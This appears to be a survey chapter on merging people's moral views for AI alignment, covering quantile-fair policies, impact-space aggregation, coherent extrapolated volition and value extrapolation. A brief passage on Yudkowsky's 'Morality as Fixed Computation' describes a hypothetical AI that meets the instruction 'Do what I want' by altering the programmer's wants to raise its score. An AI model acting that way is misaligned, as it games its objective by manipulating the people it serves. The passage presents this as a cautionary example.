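A policy is q-quantile fair if every member's rank for it is at least q. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with q of at least 1/e, about 37 percent, always exists, for any number of members with any preferences. Their proof uses the centroid, or centre of mass, of the polytope. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Each member's reward function defines such a cut, with the policies the member likes less than the centroid on one side.

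This is a modest guarantee, since a member may still prefer 63 percent of all policies to the chosen one. The centroid also does not depend on the members' preferences. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the policy with the highest possible q. They pick a value of q, calculate the reward each member would need, check whether any policy gives everyone that much, and then raise or lower q.

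They also show that the general bound cannot be improved, but their example doesn't fit their definition. In it, each person wants a different action, as Nina, Omar and Pia do, and with three actions the equal split gives everyone 5/9, which is more than the supposed maximum of 4/9. The bound is still correct, because the maximum is 4/9 if each person instead wants to avoid a different action.

A more serious weakness is that volume depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose we split "search north" into "search north upstream" and "search north downstream", and nobody cares which the boat does. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and policies that search the north a lot now fill a larger share of it. Nina therefore needs more of the boat's time to reach the same rank. The policy with the highest q now gives her about 53 percent of the time instead of 33, although nothing in the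 valley has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar effect of near-copies on the Borda rule.

### What is hard to compute, and what the experiments found

A plurality vote over policies is simple to state, but its winner is very hard to compute. Alamdari and colleagues prove this by starting from a problem known to be hard, which is to find the largest set of points in a network with no lines between them. They turn the network into a vote by making each point a person and each line a state in which the two people it joins want opposite actions. A policy can be ideal for several people only if no line joins any two of them, so finding the policy with the most votes means finding the largest such set. No fast method can reliably get even close to the best answer unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

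Approval voting is also hard when α is above 7/8. It is easy when α is at most 1/e, since everyone can then approve of the same policy. The difficulty of the Borda rule is an open question, but a q-quantile fair policy has at least q times the highest possible Borda score.

The researchers ran all these rules on a simulated inspector of five warehouses, despite the worst-case hardness. Each warehouse is normal, risky or the site of an incident, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step the inspector can visit one warehouse, which returns it to normal, while the others may get worse. Members care about different warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each member's penalties by a random factor. After they estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies, each rule took less than ten minutes to run.

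The table gives averages over ten simulations. The Gini index measures inequality between members and is 0 when they all do equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of their returns. Higher is better, and it is 0 if any member gets nothing.

| Rule | Gini, five members with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini, ten members with random sets of warehouses | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
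| Highest total | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest minimum | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Highest q | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Maximizing the total almost ignored one member. Maximizing the minimum also did badly, because it compared raw rewards and so wrongly treated large penalties as signs of great need. The policy with the highest q was the most equal in both settings, though the Borda rule had higher Nash welfare with ten members.

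The test favours rules that ignore scale. The researchers assigned the scales at random, then rescaled every member's returns to run from 0 to 1 before measuring the results. If the large penalties had stood for real harm, giving those members more would have been appropriate. The volume-based rules also depend partly on scale, because Alamdari and colleagues often break ties by choosing the policy with the highest total.

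Like most voting rules, these can probably be manipulated. But if the group learns members' rewards by watching their behaviour, a dishonest member would have to act out false values, which is harder than filling in a false ballot.

### The impact-space method

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use similar geometry for a system that faces many separate dilemmas. The dilemmas come from a fixed distribution, so the system's choices do not affect which ones it faces later. The researchers assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, as in the voter models built from the Moral Machine data.

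A system's impact is the average difference between the options it chooses and those a coin toss would choose. Suppose a kidney programme faces two equally common dilemmas. In one, patient A has waited four years longer than patient B, but B would gain two more years of life. In the other, A has waited one year longer and B would gain three more years. A system that picks A in the first dilemma and B in the second has an impact of (0.75, 0.25), meaning that the patients it chooses have, on average, waited 0.75 years longer and would gain 0.25 more years of life than patients chosen by coin toss.

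A person's welfare is the sum of the impact's components, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it. Someone who gives waiting a weight of 1 and extra life a weight of 2 gets 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. The possible impacts form a polytope, called the impact space, and each person's welfare is linear on it, just as average reward is linear in the occupancy measure. Finding the system with the highest total welfare is therefore a standard optimization problem.

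Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximizing a weighted sum. But their estimated weights, like those in the Moral Machine models, are larger for more predictable people, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify giving those people more influence.

Adding up separately estimated utilities has one advantage over fitting a single scoring function to everyone's pooled answers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a function fitted to pooled answers can give the lower score to an option that every voter prefers, even if the function is a polynomial or a small neural network. When two options are nearly identical, a unanimous preference between them has little effect on the fit, and disagreements about very different options can outweigh it. This cannot happen with a weighted sum of individual utilities, because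 if every member's utility is higher for one option, the sum is higher too.

### Random dictators in four sets of data

With the sum, as with averages, people can gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues study an alternative they call random dictatorship, in which the system follows one person chosen by lot. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only when the system is following that person. They prove that one model with some randomness in its choices can match the lottery's average results exactly, or as closely as anyone likes.

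In impact space, drawing one person for all the dilemmas gives each person the same expected welfare as drawing a new person for each dilemma, but only because the dilemmas do not affect one another. If Nina, Omar and Pia draw lots once, each expects a third of the boat's time. If they draw again every hour, two of the three possible winners want to cross whichever side the boat is on. The boat then spends two-thirds of its time crossing and only a sixth searching each side, so Pia's share doubles while Nina's and Omar's halve.

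Random dictatorship can waste almost all the achievable welfare if a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly want the opposite. To measure the loss in practice, the researchers applied it to people's choices about kidneys, food donations, language model responses and trolley problems, and compared its total welfare with the highest possible total. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people who favour each option, so 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83 to 17.

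| Choices | Welfare lost | Majority margin | Accuracy of the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The more evenly people are divided, the more welfare the lottery loses. The last column gives the share of a person's remaining choices that the linear model predicted correctly after learning from the others. For trolley problems this was only 60.1 percent, and the model did worse than a coin toss on a measure that also penalizes misplaced confidence. The 41.8 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about what people facing those dilemmas would lose.

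Adding squared features to the model improved both measures of prediction only for kidneys. In the kidney case, treating people's curved utilities as linear reduced total welfare by about 1 percent, so assuming linearity seems fairly harmless there.

### Limits on harm

The data on model responses came from 2,387 people. Some of them did worse than they would have if the system had tossed a coin, whether it maximized total welfare, learned from pooled answers or used a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also maximize the total while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a floor. They prove that this is equivalent to maximizing a new weighted sum, with extra weight for the people the floor protects. In Harsanyi's terms, the group chooses the weights by deciding how much harm it will accept.

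The system can always meet a floor set at the level of a coin toss, because it can toss a coin. But meeting the floor can make the overall result much worse. If one person's weights are the exact opposite of another's, whatever helps one harms the other, so the floor keeps both at the coin-toss level. In the experiment, most of the loss came from including a small number of people, and everyone else would have been better off if the system had left them out.

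## Coherent extrapolated volition as a function for a whole group

Most of the methods covered so far merge the moral views people already have. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes merging the views they would have if they learned and reflected more. The proposal is a goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than any person, which might be able to work out what billions of people would think. The essay describes what such a system should aim for but not how to build it.

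A person's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is what they would choose under better conditions. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A, so his decision is to ask for box A. His volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

### From people to extrapolated functions

Yudkowsky imagines people who know more, think faster, are more like the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together". Knowing more corrects mistakes such as Fred's guess. Thinking faster lets people find better ways of getting what they want. Becoming more like the people they wish they were can reverse a moral choice. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred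 would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Coherent extrapolated volition includes the condition that people grow up together because people change their minds by talking to one another. Extrapolating each person as if they developed alone would leave out the social pressures that make people kinder.

In the language of functions, let fᵢ be person i's present moral function and gᵢ the one they would have after these changes. The simplest version of the proposal has two steps:

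gᵢ = E(fᵢ) for each person i, and then f = K(g₁, …, gₙ).

E extrapolates one person, and K keeps whatever coheres among the results. But E needs more information than fᵢ contains, so it has to start from a description of each person's mind. Nina and Quinn make the same choices in the flood, but learning that group B was the largest would change only Nina's mind, because Quinn chooses by distance. People who grow up together also influence each other, so gᵢ depends on everyone's mind and E has to extrapolate the whole group at once.

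Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong with an extrapolation, though he expects to replace them with better ones. *Spread* means the extrapolation has several likely results, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when they would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B as soon as he looked inside. He might need years of education to accept some conclusions, and he would find the most distant ones incomprehensible.

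Coherence is strong agreement among many extrapolated people whose views on the matter have little spread or muddle, without strong disagreement from others. A majority isn't always enough, since a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. The system would have to compare the strength of different people's moral views, which raises the problem of a common scale again, and Yudkowsky gives no method for making that comparison.

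### A function with gaps

Suppose the rescuers learn that a school party has joined group A, and that the river is rising fastest beside A. Nina still ranks the groups A-B-C. Omar, who ranks groups by how young their members are, changes from B-C-A to A-B-C. Pia, who ranks them by immediate danger, changes from C-A-B to A-C-B. Yudkowsky sets no exact threshold for coherence, so this example requires all three to agree.

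| Groups in reach | Nina | Omar | Pia | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A (was B) | A | A |
| A and C | A | A (was C) | A (was C) | A |
| B and C | B | B | C | No answer |

The group now has a partial function, with no answer for B and C. The new facts also removed the majority cycle, though different facts could have created one where there was none.

If every extrapolated function comes from a ranking, requiring unanimity prevents cycles, as it does under Adler's Unanimity Rule. A lower threshold may not prevent them. Suppose 21 people rank 21 options, each following the same circular list from a different starting point. Each option then beats the next one on the list in 20 of the 21 rankings, and the last beats the first by the same margin. Defining coherence as 95 percent agreement would therefore still allow a cycle.

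Even one person's extrapolated function may have gaps. In a remark quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says the word "coherent" means that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition and leave options open elsewhere. It does not mean that anyone's extrapolated volition will be coherent.

His later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains why the gaps need not defeat the proposal. If people's volitions agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips but differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

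The restatement also considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could help this person by offering all three toppings and seeing which they take, or by letting them choose and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Offering all the options at once does not work for a group of people, since the rescuers' original rankings produce a tie when the boat can reach all three groups.

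### The cost of giving no answer

Leaving people to choose their own toppings does no harm, but in the flood, a function that gives no answer about B and C could leave the boat ashore while both groups drown. All three rescuers would consider that the worst outcome, so if "stay ashore" is listed as an option, they agree that it is wrong and disagree only about which group to save. A function that can return several permissible options would then return both B and C, and the crew could toss a coin. Arbital recommends something similar for two people who want different juices when there is only room to carry one kind. If there is no juice they both like, it suggests looking for one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and then tossing a coin to decide who wins.

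Whether a gap is harmless depends on what happens when the AI does nothing, and on whether the people affected can choose for themselves. Like other rules that require wide agreement, this one favours existing practices. The 2004 essay reduces this problem by requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The system should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" It also needs more agreement to steer people towards a more specific future.

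Distance and spread also weaken the case for acting more than the case for forbidding. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably would justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Requiring more agreement to steer humanity into a specific future than to prevent something makes sense when mistakes are hard to reverse. But the same act can often be described either way. An AI that ended ageing would prevent people from growing weak and sick, and it would also steer humanity into one very specific future. How much agreement it needed would depend on which description it used.

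Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rules on agreement before he finished the essay. He had come to see the proposal mainly as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure whose main purpose is to determine what procedure people would want in its place. If replacing it requires very wide agreement, people may be stuck with the programmers' mistakes. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise about removing it. He therefore moved these rules to a list of features that a later system might adopt.

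This leaves K undefined, so nobody can check whether it satisfies the Pareto condition or Arrow's independence condition. If the wishes do not cohere, one possible answer is that humanity wants nothing in this sense. Yudkowsky would not object to trying different distances of extrapolation and two orders of carrying out the steps before accepting that answer. He says the search should look only for coherence and stop when a result is good enough, to avoid picking a definition for its results. Even so, two definitions could both produce coherent results but recommend different things.

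### Minorities and threats

The first procedure would extrapolate everyone alive, and the result would decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if 80 percent of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent from the process. He refuses to build in a list of rights to prevent this, because that would impose the programmers' moral views on everyone. The safeguards he allows are an off switch and perhaps a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and can only accept or reject it.

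Critics asked why the AI should not follow each person's own volition in matters that concern that person. Yudkowsky replied that a collective procedure can choose to give people this independence, but separate individual procedures cannot change the rules between them. He also worried that extrapolating a six-month-old's mind alone might produce something very strange, because the infant's present mind contains no wish to become an ordinary adult.

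Giving more weight to strong preferences could protect some minorities. Arbital suggests that a small number of people who strongly oppose hurting animals could prevent it, because most people would gain little from hurting them. Arbital also mentions Bostrom's moral parliament, in which a group can use much of its influence on the issue it cares about most.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in that approach. Bostrom's original version starts the bargaining from a lottery in which each participant has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and each of the others values the best future at 1, an empty future at 0 and hell at −100. Under the lottery, the others can expect at most 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would therefore prefer an empty future to the lottery,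 so the 1 percent can demand almost everything in return for giving up their chance of winning. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from the lottery.

### "Right" as the name of a fixed function

Whether a group's extrapolated function would be morally right is a separate question. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains what "right" means by treating morality explicitly as a function. He begins with an AI instructed to "Do what I want." Suppose the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to obtain, and the AI can score 20 by producing 20 units of it. If the AI instead makes the programmer strongly want Y, which is easy to supply (iron atoms, for example), and produces 30 units of Y, it scores 60. The AI has obeyed its instruction by changing what the programmer wants.

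Yudkowsky compares this AI to a strange calculator. When someone presses 2 + 3, an ordinary calculator works out the sum, and only 5 is correct. The strange one works out what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. He thinks people reason about morality like the ordinary calculator, by asking a fixed question. That question includes how to keep their friends from getting hurt and how everyone can have more fun, but the full question is too complicated for anyone to write down.

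Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, states the idea in terms of the number of inputs a function takes. Let M(i, s) be the verdict that person i's current morality gives in situation s, so that changing the person can change the verdict. Yudkowsky thinks that "right", when he uses the word, names a function r(s) whose only input is the situation. His present mind determines which function r is, but later changes to his mind don't change r. If a pill made him want to kill people, M would give a different verdict for the new Yudkowsky, but killing would still be wrong by the function he means now.

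The function r includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them, so they can be mistaken about what is right. According to LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition, for each person at each moment, "right" refers to the result of extrapolating that person as they are then. If a trustworthy AI told someone that, after thinking about it for a while, they would not want to eat cows, they would have learned something about whether eating cows is right.

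This account lets moral statements be true or false without requiring any extra property in the physical world. Similarly, it is a fact that a group of 17 objects leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, though none of the objects is labeled with the remainder. Unlike the arithmetic, r may differ from person to person. If Nina's and Omar's extrapolated functions differ, "saving A is right" has a different meaning for each of them, so Nina can say that it is right, Omar can say that it is wrong, and both statements can be true. Yet they seem to disagree about a single question, and a good theory of moral language should explain how that is possible. The same difficulty arises for one person over time, since a woman of 60 may mean a different function by "right" than she did at 20.

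Yudkowsky concedes that morality in his sense is not universal, but he hopes that most humans' functions overlap a great deal. Much disagreement would then come from people's imperfect knowledge of a function they share. The definition of "right" can't settle whether extrapolated views would converge, because that depends on human psychology. Where the functions differ, he follows his own. If three people find a pie and one, a psychopath, insists on having all of it, Yudkowsky says that the fair division is still a third each.

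On this account, humanity's extrapolated volition need not match what any particular person means by "right". In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky writes that this volition would have no moral authority and that he would not have to change his opinions to agree with it. He defends the proposal, which he calls "my attempt not to be a jerk", as a way for programmers to avoid imposing their own views on everyone.

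### Why a record of choices is not enough

Even if an AI could observe everything people do, it could not determine from that alone how to extrapolate their values. Different moral theories can lead to the same verdicts. People also make mistakes, so their choices don't always reflect their values, and the AI has to decide which of a person's choices express those values and which are errors.

| What Fred values | How he decides | His choice without ignorance or error |
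|---|---|---|
| Having the diamond | Takes the box he thinks it is in | Box B |
| Having box A itself | Takes the box he values most | Box A |
| Not having the diamond | Takes the box he thinks he will like least | Box A |
| Nothing | Always asks for box A | No answer |

Every row predicts that Fred will ask for box A. Most people would find only the first row sensible, but Fred's request doesn't establish that it is correct.

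*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that further observation cannot solve the problem. The proof uses the Markov decision processes from the work on merging policies. A person has a reward function R, which represents their values, and a planner p, which turns values into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

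One theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p turns R into π. To prove it, let p be a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. Then p(R) = π for any R. Knowing exactly what a person would do in every state therefore doesn't rule out any values. Asking the person doesn't help, because their answers are also actions that a suitable planner could produce from any reward function.

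This ambiguity is much worse than not knowing the scale of someone's rewards, because some of the possible reward functions recommend opposite policies. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI does, some reward function that fits the observations makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often face many explanations of the same data and prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that explains the policy contains enough information to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs are almost as simple as that:

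- The person values nothing, and the planner always returns the policy.
- The person gives a value of 1 to whatever they actually do and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the act with the highest immediate value.
- The person gives a value of −1 to whatever they actually do and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the act with the lowest immediate value.

Reversing the signs also turns any sensible explanation into an absurd one. If the planner p and the values R explain a person's policy, so do the values −R and a planner that aims for the opposite of the values it is given. The second explanation is only a few symbols longer, so an AI can't use simplicity to tell whether someone loves or hates the things they pursue.

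Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to include the ways people go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest possible code.

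People often agree when they judge each other's values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which values are likely and which behaviour is reasonable. An AI would need such assumptions too. But the paper also cites evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even in one person over time. A group that wants to merge its members' extrapolated functions may therefore disagree about how to extrapolate them before it disagrees about what they recommend.

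The theorem is less damaging to the 2004 proposal than to methods that learn only from behaviour, because Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might have a complete readout of each person's brain. That readout would include information about how a decision came about, but someone would still have to say which of the brain's processes count as values and which as errors.

### June Ku's formal version

The philosopher and programmer June Ku has tried to write such a specification in full. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) presents it as a program in setlX, a language based on set theory. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, so nobody can run it. Its purpose is to replace phrases such as "if we knew more" with definitions.

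The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain carries out. The algorithm's steps must match the brain's causal processes and describe them compactly. Among the candidates, the program favours those that make the person's beliefs consistent and their choices suited to their aims. This preference is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and it counts against interpreting Fred as someone who always does the opposite of what he wants. Interpreting Fred as valuing exactly what he does would make him look perfectly rational, but his brain presumably doesn't choose by consulting a list of everything he will do, so that algorithm would not match its processes. The program then works out what the person's concepts refer to, starting from their sensations.

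In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku (2019) defines a person's rational utility function as the one they would reach by better meeting their own criteria for deciding what to do, what to value, and how to decide, without unrelated changes from noise or bias. To find it, the program simulates every way the person might develop and merges the resulting utility functions into one. A possible future self gets more weight if it is more likely, if its decisions better meet the person's own criteria, and if fewer of its changes come from unrelated causes.

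The program then merges people's functions. It first translates each person's concepts into the events they refer to, so that two people who describe the same event differently have utility functions over the same events. A social welfare function then picks something like the centre of gravity of these utility functions.

Ku therefore aggregates twice, once over the futures of each person and once over people. Yudkowsky would leave options open where a person might develop in several directions, but Ku's program uses a weighted compromise between those directions. It also compromises between people who disagree, so its group function has no gaps like those in the flood table. These compromises raise the usual problems of merging again. One commenter pointed out that the social welfare function only ranked outcomes, so it couldn't choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the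 best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to have it rank lotteries as well.

The same commenter noticed that the compromise depends on how the program describes the world. Treating two outcomes as one, even when everybody agrees they are the same, changes the distances between people's rankings, which can move the centre of gravity. Volume-based rules for merging policies have a similar weakness when a designer splits one action into two. Ku's first version assumes that someone has supplied the right list of outcomes.

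A commenter on Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021) describes another difficulty with relying on people's own criteria. Competition for status may shape people's moral views more than their basic principles do, and may lead many people to want to protect their present views from further reflection. If the program respected that wish, it would leave those people's moral functions much as they are now.

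## Whether people who disagree would converge under extrapolation

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would act only where people's extrapolated views agree, so it would do little if most disagreements survived extrapolation. Stuart Armstrong argues in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that further extrapolation makes agreement harder.

Armstrong imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian. We could predict little about how they treat their neighbours from their ideologies, since people of any ideology can be rude or compassionate. We could predict more about how they vote, which charities they support and what they would do with political power. Ideology would probably be the best predictor of how each would redesign the universe if they could. He thinks one person's paradise would almost always be hell for the others.

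The four's moral functions give the same choices in most everyday situations and differ more as situations become more remote. Armstrong thinks extrapolation would increase the disagreement, because one of Yudkowsky's conditions is that people become more like the people they wish they were. Those wishes depend heavily on people's ideals, and the four differ most in their ideals.

One commenter replied that the four would have more in common if they had to fit their ideals to reality. Armstrong agreed, but thought the main constraint was social reality, "which gives you convergence for cheap". The commenter answered that social pressure quickly makes people behave alike but changes their values much more slowly. If so, people who agree in everyday life may be like Nina and Quinn, who rank the flooded groups in the same order for different reasons.

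Yudkowsky replied that the AI should predict what a person would choose if they expected the same consequences as the AI does, rather than tell a simulated fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and predict an angry response. Abstract ideals would then matter much less, except where they applied to concrete situations. For example, a libertarian who could foresee daily life in a libertarian utopia might no longer want it. Yudkowsky said he had not explicitly formulated this issue in 2004 and was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges.

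His method could remove disagreements that arise because people misjudge what their ideals would be like in practice. It wouldn't help if two people foresaw the same future accurately and one of them still hated it. Somebody also has to choose how to weigh decisions against urges before the extrapolation begins, and that choice could affect whether the results agree.

### Merging before extrapolating

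Armstrong suggests that the AI first find humanity's coherent volition and then extrapolate it. If E extrapolates one function at a time and K merges functions, the AI would compute E(K(f₁, …, fₙ)) instead of K(E(f₁), …, E(fₙ)). The two orders can give different answers.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal are deciding whether their town should ban boiling lobsters alive. Each supports a ban only if they accept both a principle, that it is wrong to cause an animal severe pain for a meal, and a factual claim, that boiling causes lobsters severe pain. Assume the factual claim is true.

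| | Accepts the principle | Accepts the fact | Supports a ban now | Supports a ban after learning the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cal | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the town extrapolates first, Ben learns that he was wrong about lobsters, and a majority supports the ban. If it merges the present verdicts first, the result is no ban. That merged verdict contains no principle or factual belief for the new information to correct. The town could also merge the principle and the fact separately. Each has a two-to-one majority, so the merged view supports a ban from the start. The present majorities follow the same pattern as the judges' majorities, which accept both points against a defendant but reject liability.

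If extrapolation only corrects factual beliefs, the order makes no difference as long as the merger keeps principles and facts separate. Either way, the town bans the practice exactly when a majority accepts the principle and the fact is true. Armstrong's suggestion could therefore work for factual errors if the merged volition included people's reasons as well as their verdicts.

But the order can matter again if reflection changes people's principles. Suppose anyone who accepts both "always tell the truth" and "never hurt anyone's feelings" eventually replaces them with a principle of tactful honesty. Ada accepts both, Ben only the first and Cal only the second. If the group extrapolates first, Ada adopts tactful honesty while Ben and Cal stay as they were, and no principle has a majority. If it merges first, each original principle has a majority of two to one, and reflection then leads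 the group to tactful honesty. The merged group has resolved a conflict that Ben and Cal never faced. If they grew up together, as Yudkowsky's proposal requires, they would hear each other's views and might face it too.

Another commenter on Armstrong's post proposed that an AI should act only on what a group's present and extrapolated wishes have in common. This would protect people from conclusions they now find abhorrent, but it would also preserve mistakes like Ben's. In the flood, the three rescuers' original rankings disagree about every pair of groups, so the AI would have no instructions even after new facts had persuaded all three to put A first.

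### One person with several possible endpoints

Different routes of reflection might lead the same person to different moral functions. When Yudkowsky published his account of "right" in 2008, the commenter Marcello objected that the order in which people heard arguments, and even their mood, could affect which ones they trusted. A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts, *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), suggested that a hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about others, while a hundred stories about people treating each other badly might make them care less. A human brain can't hold all the facts about the universe, so the AI would have to choose which ones to present and in what order.

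People who hear every argument may still disagree, because the order in which they hear the arguments can matter. Suppose one argument supports giving animals' interests the same weight as humans', and another supports giving humans priority. People accept whichever argument they hear first, which then gives them grounds to reject the other. Two people with identical moral functions could hear the arguments in opposite orders and end up disagreeing, in which case extrapolation would have created their disagreement.

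In the 1990s, philosophers raised related doubts about the theory that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want. David Sobel argued that this informed version would need to know what very different lives are like from the inside. If they lived those lives one after another, the earlier ones would change how the later ones felt. For instance, a life of sheltered faith would not feel the same to someone who remembered being a sceptic. Connie Rosati argued that the ability to appreciate a life depends on one's personality. Someone who could appreciate every possible life might be so unlike the original person that the original would have no obvious reason to accept their advice.

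One reply is that people who learned about the effects of order would keep reflecting until they found a view that didn't depend on order. This works only if there is such a view, and in the example about animals there isn't. Yudkowsky's proposal would treat the two endpoints as spread and leave the question open. Another reply is that a person might have several endpoints that are all good, so choosing one at random would do little harm. That may be true when the endpoints are two flourishing societies with different customs, but it is less reassuring when the person would consider factory farming permissible at one endpoint and an atrocity at the other.

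*Mahatma Armstrong* describes a path on which each step looks like an improvement to the person taking it:

1. Armstrong wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. His second version becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. The third wonders why humans should count for more, and cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. The fourth finds sentience too vague a boundary, so he cares about all living things.
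5. The fifth can't draw a clear line between living and non-living things either, so he values everything worthwhile, including art.
6. The sixth sees something worthwhile in everything.
7. The seventh notices that animals kill each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Each version of a person can choose to become the next even though the first would reject the last. Because this kind of approval isn't transitive, an AI that checks only whether the person endorses the next step can arrive at values the original person would hate.

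Armstrong wants his present values to prevail when they conflict sharply with his extrapolated ones. One commenter objected that a deeply racist person would then never accept an extrapolation in which they had stopped being racist. The commenter suggested limiting extrapolation to two or three steps at first and letting the extrapolated person change the limit. Another commenter compared Armstrong's position to that of an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. Judged by a person's starting values, moral progress can look as absurd as a chain of mistakes.

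Yudkowsky replied with a dialogue in which he shows an AI the seven steps as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. Commenters disagreed about which step that was. One chose the first, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve a person's values. Another chose the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them. A third suggested simulating an argument between the first and last versions, and accepting the last if it persuaded the first. But the AI would need to tell honest persuasion from manipulation or hypnosis.

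Armstrong would also be suspicious if extrapolation led nearly everyone to the same place. If ten trillion starting points ended in only a thousand places, he thinks, the procedure would be determining the outcome more than people's original values were. A commenter replied that a problem can have many possible starting points and only a few good solutions. Either could explain the agreement, so the amount of agreement can't show whether a procedure is good. In the extreme case, E returns the same function for everyone, so merging is easy, but nobody's original values have influenced the result.

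### Reasons to expect agreement

Humans have similar brains and needs, and most grow up among other people. Armstrong accepts that human minds are similar compared with the range of possible minds. This similarity matters for Yudkowsky's proposal only if it is strong enough to make people agree about what to do with great power.

Small differences in values can lead to very different choices. Suppose one person gives art a weight of 51 and knowledge a weight of 49, while another reverses the weights. If neither sees diminishing returns in art or knowledge, the first would devote all of the world's resources to art and the second would devote them all to knowledge. Yet each would consider the other's ideal world about 96 percent as good as their own, so they have little reason to fight over which to choose. Armstrong's claim that one ideology's paradise is another's hell requires a deeper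 conflict, in which one person's ideal world contains something the other considers terrible or lacks something the other can't do without.

Correcting factual errors removes some disagreements, including the one between Ada and Ben. It can also divide people who now agree for different reasons, as Nina and Quinn do. So whether better information increases agreement overall depends on how many current agreements rest on mistakes.

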